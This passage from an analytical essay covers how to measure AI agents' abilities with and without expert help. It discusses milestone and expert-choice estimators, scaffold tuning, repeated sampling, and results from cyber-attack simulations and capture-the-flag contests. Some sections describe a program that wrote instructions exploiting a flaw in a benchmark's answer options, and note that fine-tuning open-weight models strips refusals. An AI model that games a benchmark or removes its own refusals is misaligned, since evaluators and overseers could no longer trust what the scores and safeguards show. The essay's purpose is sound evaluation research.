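The human times in *ProSoftArena* show why the first control is necessary. When experts took over, they spent an average of 16.0 seconds per basic task with GPT-5 and 20.8 seconds with Qwen2.5-VL, while a person doing a basic task alone needs 14.8 seconds on average. For the harder tasks, experts spent 47.5 and 62.4 seconds, compared with 83.1 seconds for a person working alone. The comparison is rough because the figures for people working alone cover all 13 programs, not just VSCode. Still, on the basic tasks the experts seem to have spent about as long helping as they would have needed to do the whole job. The 100% success rate is then very weak evidence of what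 the models can do.

Comparing expert help with generic advice separates the effect of the help's content from the effect of its timing. An expert who interrupts to explain a mistake also makes the model stop and reconsider, and a generic prompt such as "check your last step against the instructions" might work as well. If it does, the result supports the stand-in claim, because a scaffold can already supply that prompt. In the online-shop experiment, however, only specific advice helped.

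Wrong advice is a stricter version. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* gave two models true and false hints about questions that they had to research:

| Model | No hint | Wrong hint | Correct hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 29% | 26% | 46% |
| Nemotron | 13% | 19% | 34% |

Qwen3.5 did slightly worse with a wrong hint, so its whole gain from the correct hint probably came from the hint's content. Nemotron gained 21 percentage points from a correct hint and 6 from a wrong one. With 100 questions, those 6 points may be due to chance. If they are real, only the other 15 come from the correct hint's content.

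Equal compute is harder to define. In a note on ways to measure ability, METR (2026) treats agent and human scores as two curves, each showing performance as a function of expenditure, which can mean money, tokens or time. An assisted run would add a third curve. Suppose an unaided attempt costs $20, and an assisted one costs $40 in model fees plus $100 for an hour of an expert's time. The evaluator would allow two unaided attempts to match the model fees, or seven to match the total cost.

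Giving the unaided model the same budget for model fees as the assisted run, or better, the same number of tokens, tests whether the assisted model gained merely from running longer. Matching the total cost, including the expert's fee, is more informative about a real user, who could choose between hiring an expert and running the model more often. In both cases, the evaluator needs a way to choose which of several unaided attempts counts. An automatic test can do this fairly if a real user would also have it, but an evaluator who picks the best attempt with the answer key is helping the unaided model too.

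Suppose that, of the ten programs, the model publishes two alone, three with generic advice, four with equal compute and seven with expert help. The experts' knowledge explains at most three of the five extra programs. If the same experts publish six in the same time without the model, the assisted result is even weaker evidence about the model.

### Turning help into a probability

When a model almost never completes a task alone, the evaluator can't measure U directly. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the evaluator would need about a thousand runs to see one success. In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two alternative methods, one based on milestones and the other on an expert's choices. Both use assisted runs to estimate how often the model would succeed today without help. Neither estimates F(T), though their results are easy to mistake for a forecast.

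*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on tasks where the model succeeded often enough to check the methods directly.

#### Milestones

A milestone is an intermediate result that marks partial progress. The evaluator divides the task into milestones, starts the model at each one as if it had already passed the earlier ones, and measures how often it reaches the next. He then multiplies the rates:

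P(task) = P(first milestone) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(last, given all the others)

If a task has three milestones and the model passes each in 10% of its tries, its estimated chance of completing the whole task is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. A hundred tries at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, so the estimate is fairly precise. In a simulation with two milestones at 5% each, the milestone-based estimate had 9.5 times lower variance than an estimate from complete runs using about the same amount of compute.

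The multiplication is valid only if the model has to pass every milestone in the given order. Someone fixing three bugs in a program, for example, can usually start with any of them. In such cases the method counts only one route, so it leaves out successes by other routes and makes the estimate too low.

The evaluator also has to choose a starting point for each later milestone, either the model's own earlier successes or a solution written by a person, which is a form of expert help. The choice made a large difference for one task in Højmark and colleagues' test, in which the agent had to change a small program, run it and change it again. Only seven of 100 tries passed the first milestone, and their work was poor. Starting from those seven gave an estimated success rate of 0.1%, and starting from a human solution gave 4.3%. The model's actual success rate was 3% if only the final answer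 counted and 1% if it had to pass both milestones in order.

#### Expert best-of-N

If the model can't get past a milestone, an expert can help it by choosing among its proposed continuations, without writing anything himself. At every step the model proposes several, and the software sorts them from most to least probable according to the model. The expert goes down the list and picks the first one he thinks will make progress.

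The further down the list of continuations the expert has to go, the more information he supplies. The method assigns the continuation in place i a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)), so picking it counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.

| Place on the list | Probability | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| 2 | 1/6 | 2.6 bits |
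| 3 | 1/12 | 3.6 bits |
| 4 | 1/20 | 4.3 bits |

These probabilities add up to 1 over an endless list and fall with each place, so they are a reasonable guess at how often each place will hold the first useful continuation. At the end, the evaluator adds up the bits and estimates the model's chance of succeeding without help as 2 to the power of minus the total, which is the same as multiplying the probabilities.

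The method can underestimate the model's success rate because it counts one bit of help, and so halves the estimate, even when the expert accepts the model's first choice. Suppose a task has ten trivial steps, each of which the model gets right nearly every time. The expert picks the first continuation ten times, for a total of ten bits, so the estimate is 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001, although the true rate is close to 1.

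A different way of converting bits into probabilities can't fix this. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to the end of an easy task, such as printing "hello world" once the program works. Each step adds to the task's total bits but leaves the real success rate almost unchanged. Eventually the easy task has the same total as a hard one, and no formula can turn the same total into two different success rates.

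They trace the error to how the method treats steered runs. An expert's choices make success more common, so each successful run should count for less, in proportion to how much the expert changed its probability. If nearly every continuation at some step would have worked, the expert changed almost nothing and the step should count at close to full weight, but expert best-of-N never gives it more than half.

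#### The test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks involving programming, logic and arithmetic, six with GPT-4o and four with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish to measure the actual success rate, and attempted each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, they made three runs per task, with 16 continuations at each step.

The same researchers proposed an alternative, the Expert Completion Ratio, in which the expert counts how many of the continuations would make progress and then continues from the best one. If 15 of 16 would make progress at each of ten steps, the estimate is roughly (15/16)¹⁰, or 52%. If all 16 would make progress at every step, the estimate is close to 100%, so trivial steps no longer lower it.

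| Task | Actual success | Milestones | Expert best-of-N | Expert Completion Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a program twice | 3.0% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Debugging | 40.0% | 36.4% | 5.0% | 29.8% |
| Marathon pace | 25.0% | 17.6% | 0.0% | 8.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 76.0% | 66.6% | 13.8% | 64.8% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 48.0% | 31.7% | 1.7% | 36.4% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 79.0% | 39.2% | 0.4% | 36.7% |
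| Food sales | 95.0% | 76.9% | 5.5% | 69.6% |
| Fibonacci numbers | 29.0% | 24.8% | 1.7% | 36.6% |
| Freon volumes | 91.0% | 55.6% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| Repeated doubling | 96.0% | 95.2% | 0.4% | 98.4% |

The milestone estimate was too low for all ten tasks. For seven, the actual success rate was above the estimate's confidence interval. When Højmark and colleagues counted only runs that passed every milestone in order, nine of the ten rates fell inside the interval, which suggests that successes by other routes caused most of the error. In the scavenger hunt, for example, 79% of runs found the final answer but only 46% passed every milestone in order. The team had chosen tasks with a natural sequence, so the error will probably be larger for work that can be done in many ways.

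Expert best-of-N did much worse. The doubling task had eight milestones, and each only required the model to double a number. The model succeeded 96% of the time, but the method estimated 0.4%, which is what eight steps at one bit each would produce. The estimates were far too low even though the team left out failed expert runs, a choice that should have raised them.

Averaged over the ten tasks, the milestone estimates were off by 14 percentage points, the Expert Completion Ratio by 20 and expert best-of-N by 55. The Expert Completion Ratio is a large improvement on expert best-of-N, the method it would replace, but it still put the freon task at 24% instead of 91%. One possible reason is that the model can often recover from a continuation that makes no progress. On the other hand, the expert always continues from the best option, which puts the model in a better position than it would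 usually reach alone. Only one of the ten tasks had a success rate below 25%, so the test provides little evidence of how well these methods estimate rare successes, which is what an evaluator would want them for.

Expert best-of-N remains useful as a rule for giving help. The expert only chooses among the model's answers, so he can't add facts or code of his own, and the log contains every answer he could have chosen. If a model succeeds under this rule, a better program for ranking answers might one day get the same result from the same weights. The evaluator can record how far down the list the expert had to go, as long as the evaluator doesn't convert that number into a probability.

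### What forty failures can support

Sometimes the model fails every try at every milestone. In one of the original DeepMind tests, two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten unguided runs at each of a task's four milestones. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated from forty such failures the largest number of attempts a user could make while the chance of completing the whole task stayed at or below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. An attempt here is one try at one milestone.

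Forty failures don't prove that the model can never succeed. With a success rate of 8.8% at every milestone, forty failures in a row would still happen 2.5% of the time, so the calculation has to allow for a rate that high. What follows depends on what the model loses when it fails:

- If every failure sends it back to the beginning, it has to pass all four milestones in a row. At 8.8% each, the chance of doing so from any one start is about 1 in 16,600. The forty failures then support up to 169 attempts by a formula, or 185 by a computer-assisted proof.
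- If it keeps every milestone it has passed, the four successes can come at any time, with failures in between. The same forty failures then support only 10 attempts.

The lower figure seems more realistic for much computer work. A finished file stays on the disk when the next step fails, and anyone running an open-weight model can save its progress and restart from there.

Both figures rest on several assumptions. The model must pass the milestones in order, with no other route to the goal, and every try must use up one attempt. Its chance at each milestone must never rise above the rate in the test, whatever has happened before. This last assumption fails if the prepared starting points were harder than the ones the model reaches by itself, if the model learns from its mistakes, or if one lucky choice, such as a good prompt, makes all four milestones easier at once. Yanambaka Venkata and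 colleagues stress that the test doesn't check whether its success rates carry over to real use, and the other routes that Højmark and colleagues found give reason to doubt that they do.

The last assumption also fails if an expert helps the model past a milestone or if the model has a better scaffold. Forty unguided failures therefore put no limit on F(T). Covering today's expert users would require repeating the milestone runs with expert help and checking whether the model still fails them all.

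## When expert help makes the estimate too high

An assisted test overestimates later automation when the expert contributes something that software will not be able to contribute by date T. The expert may supply the hard part of the solution, recognise a good approach that no program could pick out, or steer the model away from known dead ends. The evaluator may also inflate the estimate by tuning the scaffold to the test tasks or treating a single success as a reliable ability. All five errors can produce false alarms, and evaluators can detect each of them from a detailed log.

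### Hints that contain the hard part

In *The Agent's First Day*, Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a simulated office called Trainee-Bench, in which an agent works as an intern. The instructions leave out important information, which the agent has to find in files or get from simulated colleagues. The agent's score on a task is the share of checkpoints it passes. On two hard tasks, a person gave OpenAI's GPT-4o several kinds of hints.

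| Task | Hint | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising plan | None | 0.31 |
| | Correct population figures | 0.62 |
| | The name of the mathematical problem | 0.85 |
| | Both | 1.00 |
| Event plan | None | 0.17 |
| | Valid dates and all the data files | 0.72 |
| | Also which data to use, and how | 0.72 |
| | Also the full strategy | 0.72 |

Fu and colleagues report that the average score rose from 0.24 to 0.83, although the best scores in the table average 0.86. Either figure would be misleading as a value of H, because H counts only solved tasks and GPT-4o, with hints, got full marks on one of the two tasks.

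In the advertising task, the agent had to reach as many target customers as possible within a budget. It had colour-coded maps of where these customers lived, and the first hint gave it the numbers behind the colours. The second hint was to treat the task as a knapsack problem, the textbook problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a limit. With both hints, the agent only had to apply a standard method to correct data. Its perfect score shows that GPT-4o could do this part, but not that any software around GPT-4o would have read the maps correctly or identified the task as a knapsack problem.

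The agent gained far less from its own experience. In a separate experiment, it did a set of office tasks on one simulated day, received feedback on the checkpoints it had missed and wrote down lessons. The next day it did the same kinds of task with different details. GPT-4o's score on hard tasks rose only from 0.20 to 0.24, and its score on easy tasks fell from 0.61 to 0.50. DeepSeek-R1 showed the same pattern. The lessons were often irrelevant because the agent missed a different checkpoint on the second day. Even the small gain needed some outside help, since the feedback told the agent what it should have done, such as which department to ask. The two experiments are hard to compare because the hints covered two tasks and the learning experiment covered 50 sets of two to six tasks.

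The evaluator can test whether a hint contained the hard part of the task by giving its exact wording from the log to a much weaker model. If the weaker model then succeeds too, the hint resolved most of the difficulty. A weaker model would probably have succeeded with the answer-key hints in Li and colleagues' coding experiment.

An expert who repairs a model's output can also give it a hint. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes METR's early agent tests, in which a person sometimes had to rewrite a model's refusal to do a task. The person was not allowed to add anything useful, such as a possible next step. An evaluator can check a log against the same rule.

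### Errors that only the expert notices

An expert who chooses among a model's attempts, or stops the model after a bad step, has to tell good work from bad. Software can replace the expert only if it can make the same distinction.

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, provide evidence on when it can. They ran four models on nine benchmarks, for a total of nearly 900,000 runs, and compared results that differed in only one factor: the model, the scaffold, the budget or the skill (written instructions that the model reads before it starts). One scaffold passed error messages back to the model and let it retry up to three times. The table shows how many of Qwen3.5-9B's earlier failures this scaffold turned into successes.

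| Type of task | Failures with a visible error | Failures without one |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about one supplied passage | 76.9% | 1.3% |
| Questions that combine several supplied passages | 63.5% | 1.8% |
| The same questions, with a search tool instead | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| Spreadsheet work | 21.5% | 17.4% |

In the first row, nearly all the rescued runs had failed only because the answer was badly formatted. On a hard programming benchmark, the model could see an error in at least 70% of the runs but repaired at most 2% of them, because the test results didn't show what to fix.

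With this scaffold in place, 89% of Qwen3.5-9B's remaining failures left no visible sign, so an expert who points out such a failure provides help that this kind of automatic feedback cannot. In one case, the agent made a payment although a required condition had not been met. The system did not flag the error, but a person who knew the rules would have noticed it.

Software with the right instructions could also have caught this. An optimising program wrote a skill that added the missing check and raised the score on that benchmark by 13 to 15 points with three of the four scaffolds. But the program could learn this only because it had practice tasks with reliable scores, so the same method won't work if nobody can score the practice tasks without an expert.

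The expert should log why he prefers one option before he sees how the run ends. If he can point to a broken rule or a contradiction, a program can probably make the same check. If he writes only "this looks more promising", it's unclear what the program would look for. He should also log the options he rejected, so that the evaluator can show all the options to another model and count how often it makes the same choice. The set must include sound options as well as bad ones, because a checker that rejects everything would catch every mistake.

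### Hindsight about dead ends

Suppose a task has five plausible approaches, only one of which works, and trying each one takes 100,000 tokens. An expert who has seen the other four fail sends the model straight to the right one, so the assisted model always succeeds and H is 100%. A scaffold that tries the approaches in random order can try only two of them with a budget of 200,000 tokens. It finds the right one 40% of the time, so F(T) is 40% with this scaffold.

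*Memphis*, the simulated lamp-making task, shows how much such hindsight can help. Its designers first gave GPT-6.1 Sol a budget of 7,000 Egyptian pounds and had it direct two real workers in Cairo. After five shifts, it had two lamps. They then simulated the first two shifts, with a separate copy of the model playing the workers, the shops and the city. Some trials received a 13-point hint, and five of the points describe what went wrong for earlier managers, who had refused stands that looked expensive, spent the first shift looking around and ordered the lamp heads too late.

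The table gives the number of lamps delivered in five versions of the city, which differ in details such as what the shops have in stock. GPT-6.1 had one trial in each condition and Claude Opus 5.5 had three.

| City | GPT-6.1, no hint | GPT-6.1, hint | Opus, no hint | Opus, hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 0, 2, 3 | 0, 7, 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 0, 2, 8 | 8, 6, 9 |
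| 4 | 1 | 13 | 8, 0, 0 | 0, 12, 12 |
| 5 | 0 | 7 | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 5, 3 |
| Average | 1.0 | 9.2 | 2.2 | 4.6 |

GPT-6.1 gained 8.2 lamps from the hint and Opus only 2.4. One likely reason is that the designers revised the hint twice while GPT-6.1 was the agent and added advice about its mistakes. They also used the same five cities throughout and held none out for a final test. A shortage of stands was the main obstacle in 22 of the 27 trials in which Opus delivered fewer than nine lamps. The hint warns that stands are scarce but includes no advice on where else to find them. The two models also ran in different scaffolds, and GPT-6.1 both played the city and graded the lamps, so hindsight in writing the hint may not explain the whole difference.

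The simulated technicians who wired the lamps were also always on time, which made the hint's plan work better than it should have. When the designers recalculated the hinted results with realistic delays, GPT-6.1 lost between 0.04 and 2.3 lamps per trial, depending on the length of the delays, but kept most of its gain from the hint.

Hindsight matters most when a mistake comes early and the agent can't undo it. In two of the five cities, GPT-6.1's decisive mistake was refusing to buy stands in the first hour. A scaffold that kept a record of failed attempts might help the agent avoid this mistake, but only on a task it can repeat.

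The agent could have worked out some of the hint without hindsight. For example, its instructions gave it enough information to see that it should compare the price of a stand with the whole budget. It probably couldn't have worked out that shop staff in Cairo will recommend an electrician in person but not by phone, although it could learn this by sending a worker to ask. In one trial without the hint, it did find the electrician, but it ordered the lamp heads too late. Every trial with the hint used all 13 points, so we can't tell which points produced the gain. Trials that each left out one point would help identify them.

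The main clue in the log is when the expert objects. If he stops an approach before the run shows any sign of trouble, he is using either general expertise or knowledge of earlier failures. To separate the two, the evaluator can ask a second expert, who has read no transcripts, to watch the same run and note when he would have stepped in.

### Scaffolds tuned to the test tasks

Expert help can also reach the model through corrections a programmer writes into the scaffold. This help is easy to overlook because no intervention appears in the log of the later run.

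In METR's first report on agents, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents, built on GPT-4 and an early version of Claude, on 12 tasks. They warned that their results might be too high because they had developed the scaffolds on a set of tasks that partly overlapped with these 12. For example, they had improved their web-browsing tool using four practice tasks, and one of these, listing the BBC's ten most-read articles, was also in the test.

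Kinniment and colleagues thought a large overestimate was unlikely. Apart from the browsing tool, most of their changes fixed bugs or added general advice, such as a note that the command for summarising files doesn't work on web addresses. They also had the informal impression that the agents did about as well on new tasks as on old ones. The agents failed most of the tasks, and even on the BBC task only one of the four succeeded, so a somewhat inflated score didn't threaten the conclusion that they were far from being able to acquire resources and copy themselves. The overlap between development and test tasks would have been a bigger problem if the agents had done well. Kinniment and colleagues recommended developing scaffolds on different tasks from those in the final test.

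Testing on new questions doesn't always reveal that instructions exploit a flaw in the benchmark. One benchmark that Jin and colleagues used has multiple-choice mathematics questions, many of which share an answer option that is correct whenever it appears. A program that wrote instructions for Qwen3.5-9B, based on the model's own attempts at practice questions, included a rule for choosing that option. On separate test questions, the model's accuracy rose from 11.2% to 71.5% on the 53 that had the option and fell from 52.7% to 43.7% on the other 71. Overall, accuracy rose from about 35% to 56%, which looks like an improvement in mathematics. Keeping the practice and test questions separate didn't expose the flaw because both sets contained it.

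If the test tasks are secret, developers can't tune the scaffolds they build by date T to those tasks, so an H measured with a tuned scaffold will be higher than F(T). If the tasks are public, developers may tune later scaffolds to them too. H and F(T) could then agree while both overstate what the model can do on other work.

An evaluator can detect tuning if the team records the date of each scaffold change and the failure that prompted it. She can then compare results on the tasks that led to changes with results on new tasks from a different source.

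### One success may be luck

The Opus results show how misleading a single run can be. In the fourth city, Opus delivered 0, 12 and 12 lamps with the hint and 8, 0 and 0 without it. In the hinted trial that scored 0, it had 13 lamps built, but they all used a light of unknown voltage and none counted. An evaluator with one trial of each kind might have concluded that the hint increased deliveries by 12 lamps or reduced them by 8.

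The problem remained after averaging over the five cities. In the first round of trials, Opus averaged 1.6 lamps both with and without the hint, but in the next two rounds the hint raised its average by 4.6 and 2.6 lamps.

A single success is weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. A model that succeeds in 5% of its attempts has a 5% chance of succeeding on the first, so one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5%, at the usual 95% confidence. If n attempts all succeed, the lowest plausible success rate p satisfies pⁿ = 0.05. Three successes in three attempts rule out rates below 37%, and ten in ten rule out rates below 74%.

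If the evaluator runs one assisted attempt at each of many tasks, the average can still be a fair estimate of H, but the list of solved tasks is much less reliable. The average becomes too high if the evaluator counts a task as solved when any of several attempts succeeds.

The log should therefore include every run, including those the team abandoned, and each time the expert returned the model to an earlier point. A run with four such returns amounts to five attempts at part of the task, even if the team reports it as one.

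### Could later software supply the hint?

A large gain from an expert's hints shows that the model can use the information, but not that software will find it. People who defend expert help as a stand-in for future automation can reply that software doesn't need the expert's insight, because a search tool could look the information up or a stronger model could provide it. Good evidence supports this reply for published facts.

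Jin and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B 300 short factual questions with different kinds of help:

| Help | Correct | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 263 |
| Facts from its own practice questions | 6.3% | 251 |
| An instruction to request facts it doesn't know | 2.0% | 45 |
| The same instruction, with each request answered | 60.0% | 54 |
| Passages supplied with every question | 72.0% | 34 |

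The agent's experience was almost useless here, since facts from old questions rarely answer new ones. The instruction to ask prevented most of the wrong guesses but couldn't supply the answers. Outside information raised accuracy more than tenfold. But the passages came from what Jin and colleagues call "the cited sources", which suggests that somebody had already identified the right documents, whereas an ordinary search would have to find them first.

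In another comparison, they gave Qwen3.5-9B the same 300 questions in two forms, both with the scaffold that returned error messages. The model answered 59.7% correctly when it received the necessary passages mixed with irrelevant ones, and 26.8% when it had to find them itself in a 2017 copy of Wikipedia. An expert who hands over the right passages could therefore produce an H of about 60%, while a search tool of this kind would reach less than half of that.

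Better software might narrow the gap. Jin and colleagues also compared short skills written by people (17 to 85 words) with skills that a program had developed from the agent's own attempts. The program's versions scored 11.6 points higher on the benchmark with Wikipedia search but were no better on the other five. An agent may be able to learn how to search from experience, even if it can't learn the missing facts that way.

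A stronger model can help as an adviser only if it sees the task. GPT-5.6-sol answered about 68% of the short factual questions by itself, but when it wrote Qwen3.5-9B's instructions in advance, the smaller model's accuracy hardly changed. An adviser that saw each question could have answered it directly. Stronger models may be more useful as advisers on planning tasks. In Trainee-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.64 and GPT-4o scored 0.25 on the type of task that includes the advertising and event plans. Gemini could probably have given GPT-4o some of the hints the human gave, but Fu and colleagues didn't test this.

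To decide whether software could replace the expert, an evaluator can measure how much of his contribution today's software already supplies. Let R be the success rate of the same weights when software provides the information and no person intervenes. The share of the expert's gain that software recovers is then

(R − U) / (H − U)

On the factual questions, we can treat the passages supplied every time as the expert's help. The agent recovered 2% of the gain from that help with its own facts and 82% with search on request. In Trainee-Bench, using scores instead of success rates, learning from experience recovered about 7% of the gain.

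For a fair comparison, the people who build the search tool or choose the adviser must not have seen the expert's hints. They should have the same budget and work on new tasks, and the evaluator should measure R once with search alone and once with a stronger adviser. If search alone recovers most of the gain, the assisted score is reasonable evidence about what this model could do without help from a stronger one. If only the adviser recovers it, the gain belongs in the separate forecast that allows stronger models. If neither does, software available at date T may still succeed, but the evaluator needs a reason beyond the assisted score to expect that.

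## When expert help makes the estimate too low

An assisted test gives too low an estimate when later software gets more out of the model than the expert could. Software can run the model hundreds of times, leave it working overnight and try methods that an expert would never suggest. The expert may also make the model perform worse. In both cases the test can miss a capability, which is harder to detect from a log than a false alarm. A log can't include the runs nobody had time for, or show where an approach would have led if the expert hadn't steered the model away from it.

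### Many attempts instead of a few

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of completing a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in n attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. If an expert supervises five attempts and their advice makes no difference, that chance is about 10%. If a program runs 200 attempts, it is about 98%. To match the program in five attempts, the expert would have to raise the model's chance of success on each attempt from 2% to about 55%.

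Two hundred runs without an expert can cost the same as five runs with one. In the tests behind the AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, long runs cost about $10 each on average, so 200 would cost about $2,000. Five runs cost about the same if an expert paid $100 an hour watches each one for just under four hours. If the evaluator sets the budget in tokens instead, 200 runs need 40 times as many tokens as five. The budget should then reflect how many tokens someone with the model's weights could afford, which may be far more than an expert can supervise.

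The 98% also depends on every task having the same 2% chance. An average of 2% can arise in other ways, and they lead to very different results:

| Attempts per task | Every task has a 2% chance | Half have 4%, half have none | 2% always succeed, the rest never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 2% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% | 2% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

The first two cases look almost the same after five attempts per task, so an evaluator who can supervise only five attempts can't tell whether 200 attempts would solve nearly all the tasks or only half of them.

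Attempts on the same task can also depend on one another. They may all fail for the same reason if they start from the same misleading prompt, though varying the prompts and scaffolds reduces this risk. If attempts share a computer, a later one may benefit from files or changes that an earlier one left behind. Running each attempt in a fresh copy of the test environment prevents this.

Someone also has to recognise which of 200 attempts succeeded. In a capture-the-flag competition, players solve security puzzles to find a hidden piece of text, the flag, and the organisers' computer immediately confirms whether it is right. Many tasks have no such check. At a 2% success rate, 200 attempts produce about four correct answers and 196 wrong ones. A checking program that accepts all the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones would pass about 14 answers, about ten of them wrong. Without a checker,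 picking one answer at random would be right only 2% of the time.

An attacker could check each answer by trying it on the real target, but the defenders might notice. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a judgement by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Two hundred attempts may therefore achieve less on a defended network than on a passive test network.

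Repetition helps most when results vary a lot between runs, as they do on simulated networks. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports high run-to-run variance among the agents it tested. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average. If its true success rate is 10%, thirty attempts would have about a 96% chance of at least one success. But one success in ten is compatible with any rate from about 0.3% to 45%, and at the bottom of that range all thirty attempts would probably fail.

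### Longer runs without a person waiting

Software can also give each attempt more time. The AI Security Institute tested seven models on the 32-step network and on a simulated industrial control system with seven steps. Its *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports that each tenfold increase in the token budget added roughly the same number of steps. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the test needed no special technical skill to do this.

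These gains are relevant to F(T) because the weights stayed the same. The institute also found large differences between models. At 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was the first to complete the whole attack, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports six completions in ten attempts in a subsequent update. Neither result measures what the older weights could have done with better software.

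An expert who steps in too early on a slow run can make the estimate too low. In the institute's experiments on inference scaling, about 8% of its tasks were solved only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An expert who stopped or redirected every run at 10 million would have lost those successes. A written trigger for stepping in, such as "a quarter of the budget without progress", could have the same effect.

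The benefit of longer runs may be smaller for older models. The institute and the security company Irregular, which ran similar tests, found that models from November 2025 used large budgets better than earlier ones, many of which levelled off quickly. The institute couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. It also notes that METR's results suggest extra tokens may not help with all software engineering tasks.

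Irregular proposes choosing a budget by measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when runs are too short to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that can no longer succeed. An evaluator can find the lowest cost per success for unaided runs and compare it with that of assisted runs, including the expert's fee.

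### A competition between agents and assisted people

The best direct comparison between people working with models and the same models working alone comes from a live capture-the-flag competition at a university. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 competitors over 24 hours. The organisers wrote 17 new challenges, together worth 7,700 points. Participants could use three of Anthropic's models through a chat assistant, and the researchers analysed 2,299 of the resulting messages. They also gave the challenges to four autonomous agents, each run with the same three models.

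| Agent | Solved with Sonnet 4.5 | Solved with Opus 4.1 | Solved with Haiku 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security agent | 12 of 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Claude Code | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| New York University's agent | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Cybench's agent | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The commercial agent scored 4,900 points with Sonnet 4.5, which would have put it second among the human teams. The run took about four hours and cost $95 in model fees.

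Tang and colleagues conclude that the participants were often the bottleneck. Before the competition, most said they would work with the assistant by trial and error, but the most common approach was to paste in the whole challenge with a short instruction such as "solve this". Participants usually ran whatever command the assistant suggested and pasted back the output, rejecting fewer than 1% of suggestions, so they added little except delay. The median time between a suggested command and the participant's next message was 23 seconds, including the time the command took to run, which adds up to nearly two hours for a task with 300 commands.

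People with more AI experience succeeded in 62% of their tasks, compared with 27% for people with little experience, and they encountered fewer model errors. Inexperienced users received 91% of the refusals, often because of how they had phrased the request. Some of the weakest players repeatedly pasted the same challenge into the same conversation, hoping for a better answer. Unlike the repeated sampling in the earlier calculation, these attempts weren't independent, because the previous failures were still in the conversation.

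If an evaluator had used these participants as helpers, H could easily have been lower than the agents' score with the same weights. But only three of the 41 rated themselves highly enough to count as experts, and 34 were undergraduates. The human scoreboard also seems to include competitors from outside the study. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, and for Claude Code the researchers reported the best of six versions of the prompt. The agents also had a better scaffold than the chat assistant because they could run commands themselves, so the absence of a person explains only part of their lead.

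The same study contains evidence in favour of expert help. The commercial agent's developers went back to the five challenges it had failed and gave it occasional hints. The agent solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it ahead of every human team. In one of these challenges, the agent had used its whole budget trying to start a program that needed a screen, on a computer without one. A person told it to study the program's code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code. The developers didn't report a control in which the agent tried the five challenges again without hints, so we don't know how much of the gain came from the hints. Still, H would have been higher if measured with these helpers than without them.

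Skilled players also helped by adding information. On a hardware challenge, one of the hardest in the competition, a team that contributed its own knowledge got further than any agent by solving the first part. Another team used the same assistant but added little and made no progress.

#### The same pattern in biology

In biology, too, models can do better alone than people do with them. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with access to several models did better than novices without them on seven of eight computer-based benchmarks, but the models alone often did better still. The main exception was a set of short-answer questions, so the effect of adding a person seems to depend on the type of task.

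*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of novices in a physical laboratory, suggests that participants may not have been able to use the models' full abilities. They may not have recognised wrong answers or known what to ask next. The paper also allows for the opposite explanation, that benchmarks overstate how useful the models are to untrained people. The trial did not involve expert helpers, who should be better at both asking questions and checking answers.

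### RAND's trial and its follow-up

Two reports from RAND, an American research organisation, seem at first to contain a clear example of an estimate that was too low. For *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of them could use AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, to attempt three simulated attacks from start to finish.

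Access to AI made little measurable difference. On the easiest attack, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among participants with a technical background. Most of the trial's estimates weren't statistically significant. Hardly anyone completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. Half of the participants with access had requests refused, and 40% of them had to ask at least three more times. Anyone with an open-weight model could reduce refusals by fine-tuning it.

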